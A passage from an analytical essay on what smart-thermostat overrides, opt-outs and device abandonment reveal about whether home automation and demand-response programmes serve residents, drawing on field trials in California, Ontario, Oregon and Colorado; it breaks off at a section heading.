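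*Beyond Automation* (Bourg, Godinez and colleagues, 2026) points out that utilities also routinely remove participants who opt out often, which makes the published rates look lower. Its tests, run between 2023 and 2025, covered 54 events in 63 Californian homes and recorded each thermostat's response in more detail than a simple override count.

Some thermostats rejected the utility's signal at the outset, typically because they were off or in the wrong mode. Almost all of the thermostats that consistently rejected it belonged to people who ran them by hand. A count of overrides would miss these residents, although they had withdrawn from the automation more thoroughly than someone who overrides a single event. Other thermostats did not respond, generally because they had lost Wi-Fi. The category for opting out partway through an event also included changes made by other smart home software,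 so not every recorded opt-out was a person's decision.

In the spring of 2025, Bourg and colleagues sent a new signal every hour to follow the price of electricity, and participants received up to seven notifications per event. No thermostat completed all its signals on any test day. The researchers attribute this to tiredness with the notifications and general dissatisfaction. The programme was pursuing the same goal in a different way, so residents may object to a system whose aim they accept. But completing several signals in a row is a stricter test than completing one, so the result exaggerates the drop.

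The experiment by Bailey and colleagues shows why a low override rate is poor evidence of consent. A second group of households had the same equipment but had to press a button to reduce their own consumption. They cut it by 4.8% during events, compared with 26.3% in the homes that the utility controlled. Households with no control equipment cut theirs by 5.3%, and doubling the reward for a large cut made no clear difference. Some people who won't press a button to earn a few dollars probably won't press one to escape mild discomfort either. The 4% opt-out rate could therefore reflect contentment, inertia or both.

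Thermostats accounted for 90% of the opt-outs in the controlled homes. Residents feel a cold room but may never notice that the car began charging later, much as the Nest owners failed to notice wasted energy. Part of the difference may be due to the number of devices, though, since a home with baseboard heating can have a thermostat in every room but only one water heater.

This is one of the few field results here that include winter heating, because it covers baseboard heaters. *Effects of Occupant Thermostat Override Behavior on Residential Demand Response* reports a 21% override rate for winter events, but that rate comes from simulated homes, so it depends on how the modellers expected people to behave.

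### What overrides do to the savings

For a utility, the effect of overrides matters more than their number. Sarran and colleagues found that overrides eliminated a share of the expected power reduction similar to the override rate. *Quantifying the Impact of Override Behavior on a Summer Demand Response Program*, a study of 403 ecobee thermostats in a Southern Californian programme, reports a much larger loss, half of the savings in cooling load. *Participant Overrides Can Halve the Reliability Value of Direct Load Control Programs* (Wildstein, Craig and Vaishnav, 2023) estimates that overrides can remove 60% of a programme's value as a reliable grid resource when events last three or four hours. These losses measure how much overrides hinder the utility's aim, not misalignment with the residents.

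Inferring overrides from lost savings is even riskier. Liddell, Austin and Chakraborty (2026), in *Smart Thermostat DR Gets a Makeover*, evaluated a Sacramento programme with more than 28,000 participants in 2025. In its ordinary four-hour events in 2024, the average saving per home was 1.32 kW in the best hour and 0.34 kW in the worst. Liddell and colleagues say savings fade because heat seeps into the house until the air conditioner has to run again, and because some people get too hot and turn the temperature back down.

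For one event in 2025, the utility grouped customers by how long they had kept saving energy in the past. Those who had saved for only two hours took part for only two. This grouping may suit the grid, but it is weak evidence of what customers will tolerate, because the utility could put a draughty house whose residents never touched the thermostat in the same group as a well-insulated one whose residents overrode it after two hours.

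### Patterns that separate one cause from another

A single override has many possible explanations, but a series of them can rule some out. Suppose someone turns the heating up by 2°F at about six on most weekdays. The schedule may contain a wrong entry, or a motion sensor may stop detecting the resident when they sit down to read at the same time each evening. The labels in the record can distinguish these cases, because the override would follow a scheduled change in the first and a switch to away mode in the second.

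The same pattern might also come from someone who prefers adjusting the thermostat by hand to programming a schedule. *Data-driven modeling of dynamic occupant thermostat override behavior for demand response applications*, a dissertation that uses data from 634 thermostats, treats routine overrides as noise that obscures people's reactions to discomfort. They are also noise for judging misalignment if the thermostat is a plain programmable model, because they are ordinary use. But if a thermostat is supposed to learn and never picks up a change that the resident makes every weekday, the overrides are a sign of misalignment.

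The pattern has to appear in one home's records. Kane and Sharma found morning and evening peaks in data combined from more than a thousand households, and those peaks could arise even if no resident made the same change two days in a row.

Overrides at scattered times and in both directions are better explained by guests, illness or irregular hours than by a fixed wrong goal. An erratic thermostat could also cause them. But if the setpoint just before an override was the usual one for that hour, the override more likely reflects a change in the people than in the device.

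People often adjust a thermostat again soon after changing it manually. Kane and Sharma report that within an hour of a first manual change, about 20% of users made several more in a row, 52% made exactly one more, and the other 28% or so made none. They suspect that the first group believes in the valve theory (that a more extreme setting heats or cools a home faster) and that the second misjudges what temperature will feel comfortable. Researchers should count each such series of changes as one override, since the later changes correct the resident's own choice. In a shared home, however, a quick reversal may come from another resident.

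Tomat and colleagues found that, among people who interrupted an event in its first 100 minutes, those who had waited longer lowered the setpoint further, whereas on ordinary days the largest changes came soonest. This may be because a house keeps warming during an event, while a large scheduled change on an ordinary day annoys people immediately. Bourg and colleagues report that people who opted out tended to move the setpoint about a degree past where it had been before the event.

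When many households change their thermostat settings at once, the cause is usually something outside the home. On 30 January 2019, during a severe cold spell, a fire at a gas facility left Michigan short of gas. At 10:30 that night, the state sent a phone alert asking households to turn their thermostats down to 65°F or below. Brewer and Crozier (2025), in *Who heeds the call to conserve in an energy emergency?*, compared ecobee records from Michigan with those from four neighbouring states and found that Michigan households lowered their setpoints by 1.1°F on average. A meaningful response began within five minutes. Earlier appeals by the gas utility had brought only an extra 0.4% of households down to the target.

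In the log of one Michigan home, that night's change would look like any other override, but comparison with homes in neighbouring states rules out the main alternative explanations. Those homes had the same cold weather, so the cold alone did not cause the drop. They also had the same make of thermostat, so a faulty software update would probably have affected them too.

It can also be unclear whether the resident or the software caused a change in a home's temperature pattern. Kelsven and Weber (2016), in *A Look Inside the Eye on the Wall*, followed a pilot that put Nest thermostats in 176 homes with heat pumps in Washington State, and obtained usable detailed metering from eight of them. In one home, the residents kept the heating anywhere between 73°F and 76°F by day, in no apparent order, until ten days after the installation. The temperature then settled at 75°F by day and 71°F at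 night. The Nest may have learned what the household wanted, or the residents may have given up adjusting it or entered a schedule themselves, and the temperature trace would look the same in each case.

### Lights and blinds

Most field records of automatic lights and blinds come from offices. People probably react to the conditions themselves in much the same way at home, where glare is just as unpleasant and a motion sensor can also fail to detect someone sitting still. Override rates from offices apply much less well to homes, because office workers are mostly there in daylight, often cannot move away from the window and don't pay for the electricity. At home, people can change rooms, and they use lights and blinds heavily in the evening, when privacy and sleep matter more than glare.

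In phone surveys by Pathak and colleagues, residents gave several reasons for moving blinds. One person closed them to keep the rooms cooler as the sun came round to the west side of the house, and another closed them because it was night. Residents also mentioned wanting more light. They were about as likely to report moving a shade in surveys sent at random times as in those that followed a thermostat change, which fits the idea that many of their reasons have little to do with temperature.

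An override of an automatic blind is harder to interpret than one of a thermostat. Someone who turns the heating up at least wants more heat, but someone who raises a blind that the software has just lowered may want daylight, a view or the warmth of the sun, and each reason calls for the software to act differently the next afternoon. To identify the reason, researchers would need a record of the room's brightness and temperature as well as the blind's position.

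The delay before an override is less informative for lights than for heating, because people notice at once when a light goes out, while a room takes time to cool. Many people will wave an arm to bring the light back on instead of reaching for the switch, which leaves no override in the record. Designers could count these failures by looking for motion in the few seconds after the light goes off.

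## Randomised trials of smart thermostats

Override records come from people who already have a device, so they cannot show how those people would have behaved without it. Researchers can find out by giving a device or feature to randomly chosen households and comparing them with the rest. If the groups are large enough, they should differ only slightly in other ways, such as how warm people like their homes and how often they go out.

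Two such experiments, whose results seem to conflict, involved overrides of different kinds of settings. In California, people wrote their own schedules for their new thermostats, overrode them more than once a day, and saved no detectable energy. In Ontario, a software feature adjusted people's thermostats in response to electricity prices. They rarely overrode it, and it sharply reduced their air conditioning in the afternoon.

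### Overriding one's own schedule

Brandon and colleagues recruited 1,385 Californian households at places such as malls, markets and festivals in 2012 and early 2013. They offered a random half of the households a free Honeywell thermostat with professional installation, while the other half kept their existing thermostats. About 73% of the homes offered the new thermostat got one. The researchers then tracked hourly electricity use and daily gas use until December 2013.

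Engineers had predicted that such thermostats would save these homes 1.3% of their electricity and 4.0% of their gas. Instead, electricity use changed by -0.09% and gas use by +1.70%, and neither figure differed significantly from zero. The gas result is the more informative one. Its margin of error runs from a saving of about 2% to an increase of nearly 6%, which excludes the engineers' prediction. For electricity, the margin runs from a saving of about 4% to an increase of about 4%, so a saving of 1.3% remains possible. (Brandon and colleagues write that their fullest model rules it out, but the standard error they report for that model is too large.)

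This thermostat was barely adaptive. Its software learned how the house warmed and cooled so that it could move efficiently between scheduled temperatures, but the residents chose those temperatures. Nearly all of them set a schedule, at least half on the day of installation. The schedules averaged 64°F for heating and 79°F for cooling, slightly more economical than the 68°F and 78°F that the US Department of Energy recommends.

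To see whether people kept to these schedules, Brandon and colleagues used a log of almost four million events from 372 of the homes. The log did not record whether a temperature change was scheduled or manual, so they inferred this from the second at which it happened. A scheduled change should take effect at the start of a minute, whereas a person is equally likely to press a button at any second. Changes did bunch at the start of the minute and were spread evenly over the rest of it. They therefore counted any change in the first three seconds as scheduled and all others as overrides.

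This rule misses about one override in 20, because a person acting at a random moment has a 3 in 60 chance of doing so in those three seconds. It is harder to measure how often the rule counts a scheduled change as an override. That would happen if the change took effect a second or two late, and the log has a small excess of changes just after the cut-off.

By this count, people overrode their schedules 1.7 times a day on average. The log covers only July 2012 to January 2013, although the energy records continue for another 11 months. It therefore describes people's first weeks or months with the thermostat, when some of the Nest owners also changed settings out of curiosity. Nobody knows whether the Californians kept overriding at the same rate.

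In most of the overrides, people chose comfort over saving energy. Heating overrides averaged 67.5°F, compared with 63.9°F for scheduled heating, and cooling overrides averaged 77.5°F, compared with 78.9°F for scheduled cooling. Kane and Sharma found a much more even split between changes that raised energy use and changes that lowered it. The difference may be because the Californians had chosen such economical schedules that they had little energy left to save.

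The software had not chosen the temperatures that people overrode, so these overrides did not dispute its judgement. Someone who programs 64°F in September and turns the heating up to 68°F in December may have guessed badly, changed their mind or given in to a temptation they had planned to resist. Or someone else in the household may have made the change.

A few households seem to have planned their overrides. They scheduled the heating to drop to about 55°F in the morning, which in effect turned it off, and then turned it up by hand at a different time each afternoon or evening. Brandon and colleagues think these people knew when they would leave home each day but not when they would return. For them, a daily override was a sensible way to use the thermostat and didn't mean the schedule was bad.

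### Whether overrides explain the missing savings

Brandon and colleagues argue that people's behaviour cancelled the savings engineers had predicted. As evidence, they sorted the Northern Californian homes with the new thermostat by how many temperatures residents scheduled and how often they overrode the schedule. Homes that scheduled more than the median number of temperatures used about 8% less gas than the control group, and the top tenth used about 19% less. The tenth with the most frequent overrides used about 32% more.

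These comparisons do not show cause and effect, as the researchers warn. Random assignment made the two original groups comparable, but sorting one of them by what people did afterwards undoes this. Suppose a couple has a baby. They heat the house more and also adjust the thermostat more often, so their home is counted among the frequent overriders. The researchers then compare it with a control group in which most homes have no new baby. Frequent overriding will appear to increase gas use a lot, even if the baby is the reason for all the extra heating.

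One of their results shows how large such differences can be. Of the homes offered a thermostat, 179 had no usable log, and 143 of those never got a thermostat because the residents declined it or the installation failed. This group used about 12% more gas than the control group. The thermostats can hardly have caused that difference, since most of these homes didn't have one.

The experiment shows that installing the thermostat saved no detectable energy on average. Overrides are a plausible reason, but the experiment did not test this. Residents in the control group may already have been using their old thermostats about as efficiently, and the researchers had no information about those devices. The researchers could have tested the effect of overrides by making them easier in some homes than in others, for instance by giving only half the homes the phone app.

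The choice of comparison also affects such results. In Britain, the Behavioural Insights Team (2017) ran a randomised trial in 276 homes that compared the Nest with a "modern suite" of programmable timers, room thermostats and radiator valves. Such a trial measures what the Nest adds to good ordinary controls, which may be much less than it adds to an old dial thermostat. Brandon and colleagues put the savings in this work and in a similar Californian study at about 1% to 6%.

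### A thermostat that responded to prices

Blonz, Palmer and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices*, studied software that did change residents' schedules. Most households in Ontario pay more for electricity at busy times, and in the summer of 2019 the most expensive period was from 11 am to 5 pm on weekdays. A feature of ecobee's eco+ software can cool a house slightly before the price rises, then raise the setpoint by 1°F to 4°F so that the house gets warmer. A slider from 1 to 5 controls how strongly it does this. The default is 4, and 1 in effect turns the feature off.

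On 6 August 2019, ecobee invited a randomly chosen group of customers, who did not know they were part of an experiment, to enrol in eco+. The main analysis covers 2,133 thermostats with motion sensors, of which 1,319 belonged to invited customers. About 80% of those customers enrolled, but the price feature became active for only 367 of them, because they also had to enter their electricity company and confirm their price plan.

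Blonz and colleagues compared everyone who received the invitation with everyone who did not, because comparing those 367 households with everyone else would have caused the same sorting problem as in California. Setpoints in the expensive period rose by 0.398°F on average across all the invited homes. The invitation raised use of the feature by about 24 percentage points. Scaling up the difference gives an increase of roughly 0.398 / 0.24, or 1.7°F, per home that used the feature (their exact estimate is 1.68°F).

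This calculation assumes that the invitation affected setpoints only through the price feature. eco+ has four other components, and 701 invited households enrolled without activating the price feature. If the other components also raised setpoints, the estimate is too high. But the increase was concentrated in the expensive hours, which suggests that the price feature caused most of it.

Air conditioners in the homes that used the feature ran for 7.3 fewer minutes in each expensive hour, a reduction of 88%. The residents felt much less of a change than this might suggest. Blonz and colleagues measured discomfort in each hour as

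discomfort = |actual temperature − preferred temperature| × H

where H is 1 if the sensors detected motion during that hour and 0 if they did not. For the preferred temperature, they used the household's average setpoint for the same hour and weekday in July, before the invitation. A house at 74°F whose residents prefer 72°F therefore scores 2 if someone is home and 0 if it is empty. The feature raised average discomfort by only 0.2°F to 0.25°F in the expensive period, partly because many homes were empty and partly because a house takes about three hours to warm up noticeably.

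The researchers counted an override when someone changed the thermostat to get more cooling during the expensive period, on a day when no manual hold was in force at 10 am. This happened on about 5% of days. The rate was above 6% when it was hotter than 80°F outside and 2.8% when it was 70°F or cooler. While an override lasted, it cancelled the feature's effect on the setpoint. The researchers estimated that effect at -0.4°F during override hours, with a margin of about 2°F either way, and +1.7°F during the other hours.

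In records from the summer of 2018, the gap between the actual and preferred temperature widened quickly just before people overrode the thermostat. Some of this came from people arriving home, since the measure jumps from zero when someone walks into a warm house. But indoor temperatures were also rising, and motion did not increase enough for arrivals to explain all the overrides.

This is good evidence that discomfort leads to overrides. But in 2018 people were overriding their ordinary settings, much as the Californians were. The price feature did not exist until the following year, so this evidence cannot show why people overrode it.

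Ontario's rate of 5% of days and California's 1.7 overrides a day measure different things. The Californian count includes changes at any hour and in either direction, while the Ontario count includes only requests for more cooling on weekday afternoons. The Ontario households had also owned their thermostats for at least a year.

### Whether few overrides mean acceptance

Blonz and colleagues conclude from the low override rate that people were willing to accept slight discomfort for savings. They note that overriding takes little effort. Most people evidently knew how, since 1,649 of the 2,133 households did it at least once, but many of the households had nothing to object to.

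The researchers divided the homes into three equal groups by how often the sensors had detected motion during the expensive hours in July. The feature reduced air conditioning by about the same amount in all three. Only the households that were often home had measurable discomfort, averaging about 0.5°F to 0.6°F between 7 am and 7 pm. Blonz and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly because their measure counts an empty house as comfortable.

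The feature served the absent households well, because it stopped cooling rooms nobody was using. But their lack of overrides isn't evidence that they accepted it, because nobody was there to object. If all the overrides came from the third of households that were often home, an overall rate of 5% would mean a rate of 15% in that group.

The 5% rate is also close to both groups' rate before the invitation, when daytime overrides occurred on 5% to 6% of days, so it reflects how often people override a thermostat in general. Only an increase in overrides among the invited households compared with the others after 6 August would be evidence that people objected to the feature. The experiment allows that comparison, but the article's main results concern how the feature performed with and without an override in force.

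The count may omit some people who rejected automation. Before the invitation, the average thermostat was on a manual hold, which blocks the eco+ features, for about 20 minutes of every daytime hour. Blonz and colleagues left out days when a hold was already in force at 10 am. This excluded overrides that could not have been reactions to that afternoon's price change, but it also excluded anyone who kept the thermostat on hold permanently.

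Slider settings are a second way to judge whether people accepted the feature. Of 1,151 enrolled households, 72% had the same setting in late January 2020 as when they signed up. Of the 318 that changed it, 45% chose a stronger setting. Another 100 households chose a setting of 1 during enrolment, and 76 moved the slider to 1 later.

The households that chose a stronger setting are the best evidence of acceptance, because they increased the automation after living with it. The 72% are much weaker evidence, because ecobee had preselected a setting of 4 and the average stayed just below that. Many of these households probably never experienced the price feature, since only 367 of those in the main analysis activated it. Most of the slider records also come from after September, when few people were still using air conditioning.

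Nobody randomised the slider's default setting. If ecobee had started half of the households at 2 and the other half at 4, the slider records would be far more informative. If both groups had stayed where they started, the 72% would mostly reflect inertia, but if they had drifted towards the same setting, that setting would probably be one people wanted.

The later Canadian experiment by Bailey and colleagues comes closer to separating acceptance from inattention. The researchers randomised event timing separately for each household, so they could compare each home's consumption on days with and without an event. They also recorded when people used the app.

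In the homes that the utility controlled, consumption during events fell by about 22% on days when nobody used the app and by 25% on days when somebody did. The override button was in the app, so on days without app use, nobody had opened the screen where they could override the event. Some residents may have read the notification and decided to let the event go ahead, but others may not have noticed it.

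### Changes small enough to miss

People can only override a change if they notice it or its effects. Nest's Seasonal Savings feature relies partly on people not noticing. Over two or three weeks, it makes small changes to a household's temperature schedule to save energy. In winter it lowers night-time temperatures first and by the largest amounts, then makes smaller changes for the hours when people are up and at home.

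Nest Labs' *Seasonal Savings* (2013) describes a trial that the manufacturer ran with beta testers in March 2013. The trial had no control group, so the company estimated the savings by modelling how long the heating would otherwise have run. Of 454 eligible thermostats, 368 completed the process, and their scheduled temperatures fell by 1.5°F on average.

In 106 of those 368 homes, someone changed the temperature while the software was adjusting it. Scheduled temperatures in these homes fell by 0.97°F, compared with 1.74°F in the others. The company calculated that these changes reduced the potential savings by about a quarter. Half of the participants answered a survey, and only 9% of those respondents said they were less comfortable with the new schedule. Without a control group, it is impossible to know how many of the 106 households would have adjusted their heating in March anyway.

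Energy Trust of Oregon's *Nest Thermostat Seasonal Savings Pilot Evaluation* (2017) is more reliable, because outside evaluators carried it out and the pilot had a randomised control group. Participating thermostats ran the heating for 4.75% less time in the winter of 2016–17, but cooling fell by only 0.81% the previous summer. Fewer than 5% of participants opted out.

Over half of the participants who answered a survey had noticed the changes, more than Nest had hoped. About a third of those who noticed found their homes less comfortable and overrode some or all of the new settings. That is roughly one respondent in six, several times the share of participants who opted out. The survey may exaggerate how many people noticed, because its questions were directly about temperature changes.

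Google Nest (2024) summarises its own randomised trials, conducted between 2017 and 2020, and reports average savings of 4.1% for heating and 3.3% for cooling. The trials targeted 1.9 million thermostats, and about half of the owners opted in.

According to Google, Seasonal Savings also makes smaller changes the following week if it lowers the temperature by 2°F and the resident turns it back up. Residents who notice a change and dislike it therefore get a milder version, while those who don't notice get the full one. This may suit everyone if people care only about changes they can feel. But the feature also tends towards the largest change that each household will tolerate without intervening, which could be larger than the residents would have chosen.

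### Whose goal the thermostat serves

An energy-saving thermostat can serve the resident's comfort, the resident's bill or the electricity grid. In an empty house on a hot afternoon, these goals hardly conflict, because turning the cooling down lowers the bill and helps the grid without making anyone uncomfortable. When someone is home, the goals conflict, and what an override means depends on which goal the system was serving and who had chosen the setting.

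| System | Main aim | What the household gains | Whose setting an override replaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeywell thermostat (Brandon and colleagues) | Less energy use, through residents' own schedules | Easier control and possible savings | The residents' own |
| eco+ price feature (Blonz and colleagues) | Less cooling at expensive times | C$0.22 to C$0.29 a day in summer | The software's |
| Seasonal Savings (Energy Trust of Oregon) | Less heating and cooling all season | A slightly lower bill | The software's |
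| Utility control (Bailey and colleagues) | Less electricity use in three-hour events | C$1 to C$6 for each large enough cut | The utility's |

The Honeywell thermostat followed its owners' schedules, but its design favoured saving energy. It showed people how their settings compared with those of similar households. When someone overrode the schedule with a temperature that used less energy, it also asked whether to make the change permanent. Brandon and colleagues describe no such question for overrides that used more energy, so a household that wanted a warmer schedule would have had to edit it unprompted.

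The trial measured success by energy savings, and nobody measured whether residents were better off. A comfortable household that saved no energy therefore counted as a failure. Its residents may still have benefited, for example if the phone app let them warm the bedroom before getting out of bed and their gas bill stayed about the same.

On 18 days, the Californian utility PG&E asked its customers to save electricity between 2 pm and 7 pm, and households with the new thermostat used 4.2% less in those hours than the control group. They did not respond detectably to alerts from the state's grid operator. Brandon and colleagues tested many subsets of their data, so a result from only 18 days could easily be a coincidence.

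In Ontario, the electricity price gave households a financial reason to use less power when doing so helped the grid. Blonz and colleagues estimate that giving away 100,000 thermostats, with the same take-up as in their experiment, would reduce demand by 8 to 11 megawatts late on a summer afternoon. Each household using the feature would save about C$20 to C$27 over a summer, which also serves the residents' goal if they would rather have the money than the cooling.

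For people who were often home, the savings were between C$0.37 and C$0.57 a day for each degree of discomfort. Blonz and colleagues present this as the trade-off these households were making, but a household makes a trade-off only if it is aware of both sides. If someone would gladly have paid a dollar a day to stay cool, but never connected the warm living room with a setting they had skipped past in August, the feature was misaligned with them even if they never overrode it.

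Other programmes put more emphasis on helping the grid. Renew Home's Energy Shift makes small temperature changes throughout the day for people who have opted in, and Canary Media's *As utility costs rise, can ‘background’ smart thermostats offer relief?* puts their number at about 5 million across the United States. In and around Phoenix, these changes relieved the grid at peak times nearly as well as the local utility's demand response programme.

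*The grid needs flexibility households can live with*, published by Latitude Media, is the company's own account of a large randomised trial. In July 2025 the company adjusted about 640,000 thermostats in the area served by PJM, an American grid operator. It estimates that this reduced demand by about 380 megawatts between 5 pm and 6 pm on 29 July, or roughly 0.6 kilowatts per thermostat. The company argues that people stay in the programme when the changes don't disrupt their comfort. That is plausible, but the trial measured demand, so we can't learn from it whether residents would still agree if they knew when the company had changed their thermostats and who had benefited.

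The organisations that run these programmes may also have their own reasons to keep people enrolled. Energy Trust of Oregon paid Nest for every thermostat that joined Seasonal Savings. Its evaluators suggested reducing opt-outs and overrides by emphasising the savings in marketing and making the temperature changes less aggressive. Better marketing might help people who had misunderstood the feature, but only changing the feature would help those who understood it and were too cold.

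*Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Willingness to Accept Discomfort* (Brown, Myers and Shaffer, 2026) describes a trial that began in June 2026. The researchers plan to notify households with smart thermostats about periods of very high electricity prices and to vary the attributes of these events at random until June 2027. If the price and the temperature change vary independently, the researchers could estimate how much discomfort people will accept for a given saving. They would still need to know which households had read the notifications, because people who had not would also appear to accept whatever the thermostat did.

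## Switching features off and giving devices up

People who dislike an automatic feature can stop paying attention to it, switch it off, run the device by hand or take it off the wall instead of continuing to override it. These responses have many causes unrelated to the system's goals, even though they look like stronger objections than an override. Once someone gives up the feature or device, their overrides stop too.

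| Exit | What the device records | What it may mean if the system is misaligned | Other common causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the system | No input while the automation keeps running | The resident has given up correcting it | Contentment, absence, lost interest |
| Switching off one feature | A changed setting | The resident wants the device without that feature's aim | A poor sensor, battery drain, a confusing menu |
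| Returning to manual control | A permanent hold or an empty schedule | The resident rejects most of the automatic choices | Irregular hours, habit, the effort of programming |
| Removing the device | Nothing further | No setting gave the resident what they wanted | Moving house, a broken part, cost, privacy |

Removing the device is abandonment, and the other ways of opting out are forms of disengagement. Switching off one feature can be more informative than removing the device, because the person usually keeps the same device and app, so the decision is probably about that feature. For example, the 76 households that turned off eco+'s price response after enrolling had not given up their thermostats. Even then, the person may not object to the feature's goal. The Arizona developer left Auto-Away off because he distrusted its sensor.

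Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5% of households a year remove a thermostat because they move, it breaks or they buy a better one. Another 1% of households with a well-aligned thermostat remove it out of frustration, as do another 5% of those with a misaligned one. A removal is then about 1.7 times (10/6) as probable if the thermostat is misaligned. If researchers could exclude the moves, breakdowns and upgrades, the ratio would be 5. A removal is therefore much better evidence when somebody has recorded the reason for it.

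### Why people stop using smart devices

For *Why We Use and Abandon Smart Devices* (2015), Koehler, Lazar and colleagues recruited 17 people through a technology company. Each chose a personal goal, such as losing weight or relieving neck pain, and could spend up to $1,000 on devices that might help. About two months later, the researchers interviewed them about 49 devices, including 14 they had obtained outside the study. Most of the devices were wearables, such as activity trackers and posture sensors, so the study offers only indirect evidence about home automation.

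The researchers write that participants abandoned almost 80% of the devices, but this figure combines different outcomes. Participants had stopped using 22 of the 49 devices and had no plan to use them again. They intended to go back to another 11, and they still used five for non-smart functions, such as an alarm. Ten were in regular use and one had not arrived. If abandonment means giving a device up for good, the rate was about 45%.

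Some participants thought the devices suited other people better, such as athletes or the elderly. Others learned nothing useful from the data, or found charging and maintaining the device too much work. One man forgot to charge his device one day and never charged it again. He thought he would still be wearing it if it had always been charged.

People sometimes kept devices that did not help them and stopped relying on ones that did. One man wanted to relieve pain in his neck and shoulders, but bought a tracker that counts steps. He did not care about its default target of 10,000 steps a day ("If I get it, I get it"), yet he was one of the seven people still using a device at the end. Another man had learned from a heart-rate monitor how to calm himself in social situations. He stopped relying on it after hearing that it was inaccurate, although he had not checked this and its readings had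 not seemed far off.

A device can also become unnecessary because it has worked. One participant no longer needed a step counter once he had a good enough idea of how far he walked each day. A Nest owner who switches off the learning once the schedule is right is in much the same position. The log would show a disabled feature, which a researcher might mistake for dissatisfaction.

Most of these participants had not paid for their devices themselves, and one said he would have valued his more if he had. *An Exploratory Study for Understanding Reasons of (Not-)Using Internet of Things* (Garg and Kim, 2018) instead surveyed 489 Americans who had chosen to adopt connected devices. It sorted the written reasons for limiting or stopping use into five groups, and an answer could fall into more than one.

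| Reason for limiting or stopping use | Responses |
|---|---|
| Problems with the device, such as discomfort or too many features | 72 |
| Money, time and effort | 57 |
| Lost motivation, including lost novelty | 43 |
| Too much information, or information that was wrong or unhelpful | 34 |
| Privacy | 32 |

Garg and Kim had no category for devices that pursued the wrong goal, though their other categories may include some complaints of that kind. One respondent stopped using and upgrading a device because the long-term savings, such as on energy, did not justify the cost of maintaining it. If the device's goal was to save money, the owner shared that goal and the device failed to achieve it, which is a good reason to give it up but isn't misalignment.

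Everyone who mentioned privacy also gave another reason. Among people who had stopped using a health device, 76.9% said that privacy concerns had affected the decision slightly or not at all. Privacy seems to have been a minor reason for stopping, but a privacy objection can also be an objection to a device's goals. A thermostat that sends its manufacturer data on when a house is empty may be serving the manufacturer as well as the resident. Someone who removes it for that reason is objecting to whose interests it serves, even if it keeps the house at the right temperature.

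### Why people keep home devices longer

Garg and Kim found 12 people who had given up home automation, a category that included thermostats, blinds, smart plugs and voice assistants, and 45 who still used it. That means 21% had stopped, compared with 30% for health devices. The home automation group is too small for a reliable comparison, but a lower rate for home automation would not be surprising.

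People stop using an activity tracker if they forget to charge it or put it on, but a thermostat they forget about stays in use until someone takes it down. In Koehler and colleagues' study, participants still used both smart scales after two months, but only one of the 13 smart watches. Garg and Kim found that habits formed more consistently around fixed devices, such as locks, blinds and thermostats, than around wearables.

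So many people stop wearing a tracker through neglect that stopping is weak evidence about the tracker's goals. Removing a thermostat takes deliberate effort, so it should be stronger evidence, provided that the household hasn't moved and the device isn't broken. Because removal takes effort, a thermostat that is still on the wall is weak evidence that anyone likes what it does.

A household may also never start using a feature because it is hard to learn. *Learning to live in a smart home* (Hargreaves, Wilson and Hauxwell-Baldwin, 2017) followed ten English households through a nine-month field trial. The researchers interviewed residents before the installation, within two months of it and after six to nine months. No single product did everything the researchers wanted, so they installed up to three systems in each home, each with its own interface. Residents could schedule their heating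 and appliances or write rules, such as turning the radiators off when a window was open.

The households spent a lot of time learning to use the equipment and had very little support. Hargreaves and colleagues conclude that having to adapt to such systems can limit how much people use them. This makes the logs hard to interpret. If a home has no rule for open windows, the residents may have considered one and rejected it, or they may never have found the right menu.

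Most participants had hoped to save energy, but the researchers found little evidence that the equipment would save much. They also note that people can turn against a familiar technology when it develops faults, when newer products appear, or when they have children or move home. If a household gives up its devices after a child is born, that may show only that the household has changed.

Other long-term research also points to effort and changing needs. Jakobi, Ogonowski and colleagues (2017) equipped 14 households with smart home technology for 18 months. They recommended that designers pay more attention to household practices during setup and provide displays that can adapt to people's changing needs. Korus-Du and colleagues suggest that the extra work automation creates may lead people to avoid information and stop monitoring their heating. People who do this have disengaged, even though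 the software still controls the temperature.

### How departures lower the override count

Suppose that 100 homes have the same automatic feature. Twenty are dissatisfied with it and override it 3 times a day, while the other 80 are satisfied and override it 0.5 times a day. The average number of overrides per home is

(20 × 3 + 80 × 0.5) / 100 = 1.0 a day.

Ten of the dissatisfied homes then switch the feature off. The average among the homes still in the record falls to

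(10 × 3 + 80 × 0.5) / 90 = 0.78 a day.

The manufacturer sees 22% fewer overrides per home, although the feature works no better for anyone than it did before.

A real improvement could produce the same average. If nobody had left, but a software update had reduced overrides in the 20 dissatisfied homes from 3 a day to about 1.9, the average would also be 0.78. The manufacturer can tell the two cases apart by comparing the same homes before and after. The 90 homes that kept the feature averaged 0.78 both before and after the others left, whereas a real improvement would have lowered overrides within the same homes.

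Selective loss also affects software that learns from overrides across many homes. Before the departures, the dissatisfied homes produced 60 of the 100 daily overrides. Afterwards, they produce 30 of the remaining 70, or 43%. If the software gives every override equal weight, the homes it serves worst now have less influence on what it learns.

The effect depends on how many people leave. The consulting firm Guidehouse evaluated AC Rewards, Xcel Energy's thermostat programme in Colorado, after the summer of 2020 and reported average losses of 4% of devices a year (in Xcel Energy's *Summary of 60-Day Notice*, 2022). But about two-thirds of the devices had joined within the previous year, many of them that summer, so they had had little time to leave. The groups that enrolled earlier lost between 6% and 9% a year. Of the 440 devices enrolled in the first year, 309 remained by autumn 2020, a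 loss of 30%.

Suppose the households still in a programme opt out of 20% of events. If 4% of the original households have left, and all of them would have opted out of every event, the rate for the whole group would be about 23%. If 30% have left, the same assumption gives 44%. An override rate based on the remaining households is therefore fairly reliable after one year of small losses, but much less so after several years.

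Guidehouse had little evidence about why people had left. Nobody documented the reasons before 2020, and most of the roughly 300 reasons recorded that year were uninformative. Ten people mentioned discomfort during events, eight had misunderstood the requirements, and two disliked how the programme cooled their homes in advance. Of the 1,077 devices that had dropped out since 2016, 182 were missing from a software supplier's file, so some of those households may never have decided to leave.

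Some people may also have blamed the wrong system. Several AC Rewards participants also had eco+ and could not tell its adjustments from the utility's. Another utility told the evaluators that customers were more likely to drop out of its programme if they had also joined a thermostat maker's energy-saving programme. They may have left because of what the other programme did, or because two sets of adjustments were too much for them.

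Program rules also affect who leaves. The terms Xcel Energy filed in 2019 for AC Rewards in Minnesota let it remove customers who opted out often, as other utilities do. Customers who quit within a year could not rejoin for 12 months. Those who had accepted a free thermostat could be charged for the equipment and its installation if they left within two years, so some dissatisfied customers had a financial reason to stay.

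### When customers could not override

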